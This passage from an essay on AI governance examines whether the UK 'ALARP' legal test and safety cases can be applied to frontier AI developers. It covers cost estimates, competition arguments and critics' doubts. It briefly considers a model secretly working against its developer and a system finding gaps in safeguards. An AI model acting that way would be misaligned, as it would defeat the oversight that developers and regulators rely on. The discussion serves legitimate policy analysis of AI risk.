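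British duty holders have the same interest. The refrigeration company estimates the cost of its own valves, but an inspector can ask a supplier for the price, and a court can convict the company if it cannot justify its decision. An outsider would find it much harder to check what a month's delay costs an AI developer, or how much a filter annoys its customers. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators could require detailed information about a company's risk estimates and might have to make their own, which would take considerable effort and expertise. Regulators would need to treat the company's cost estimates the same way.

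Fraser and Bello y Villarino want the law to state that uncertainties must be resolved in favour of precaution. That would help if somebody enforced it. Otherwise, a developer could call its risk ALARP whenever it did not want to spend more. A voluntary claim would still have some value if the developer published the safeguards it had rejected and what each would have cost, because a rival that had adopted one of them for far less could then challenge the estimate.

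### Competitors as "trouble"

An AI developer might argue that a delay would let a competitor overtake it, and that this counts as "trouble" under the test in *Edwards*.

Part of this argument is sound, since a developer could presumably count the income it loses during a delay as a cost, as a nuclear operator can during a shutdown. But it would still have to show that the loss was grossly disproportionate to the risk averted, and even a £5 billion loss may not meet that test if the risk is catastrophic. The developer also could not argue that the delay would ruin it, since ability to pay does not count.

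A more serious version of the argument is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead, the world may be in more danger than before. This resembles the argument against the undersea valve that would have endangered divers. A developer may argue this way, but it would have to show, with evidence, which competitor would overtake it, how soon, and why that competitor's model would be more dangerous.

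Koessler and colleagues want the rules to define the baseline clearly, because otherwise every company could excuse its own recklessness by counting its competitors' models as background risk. One possible rule, modelled on ONR's treatment of neighbouring sites, would forbid a developer from lowering its standards because a competitor's are lower. A limit that bound every developer would be better still, because a developer could then stop without letting a careless competitor take the lead.

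### Objections to any safety case

A developer could avoid some of these difficulties by dropping ALARP and claiming only that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Other critics doubt that developers can support any such claim, however they word it.

Feakins and colleagues discuss AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's argument that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse. He would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to documents written to confirm a decision. This only partly answers him, because someone writing a safety case is still trying to reach one particular conclusion, whereas someone writing a risk report can conclude that the risk is high.

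Greenblatt also doubts that companies could show that a catastrophe is very unlikely if AI systems overtake the best human experts within a few years. Suppose the chance of catastrophe must be no more than 1 in 1,000, and the developer's evidence leaves a 3 per cent chance that its model is secretly working against it. Even if the developer ignored every other danger, it would have to show that its remaining safeguards would fail against such a model at most one time in 30. It would also need to show that a hostile government could not steal the model and run it without those safeguards.

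Collman and colleagues, who don't speak for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a whole, explain why tests cannot supply this evidence. A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. The developer may also not have thought to test for the ability that matters. And if a system is good at finding gaps, closing 99 per cent of them may stop only 1 per cent of its attempts. Oil companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to find risks that nobody had written down. Collman and colleagues found that the AI frameworks they reviewed made little allowance for such risks.

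These objections apply to the claim that a model is safe enough, whichever formula the developer uses, but they are weaker against the part of an ALARP argument that compares safeguards. A developer can measure that one filter blocks 95 per cent of a set of harmful requests and another blocks 60 per cent, without knowing how likely an attack is. That may be enough to choose between filters of similar cost, but it does not show that the developer need not add more safeguards, or that it should release the model at all.

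The critics also doubt that developers would stop if they could not make a safety case. Greenblatt expects competition to keep them from stopping, and thinks a company more responsible than its rivals might even be right to continue. Collman and colleagues want a company to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. They note that Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that this promise was missing from its March 2025 policy. A nuclear operator has less choice, because ONR can shut down a plant if it does not accept the safety case.
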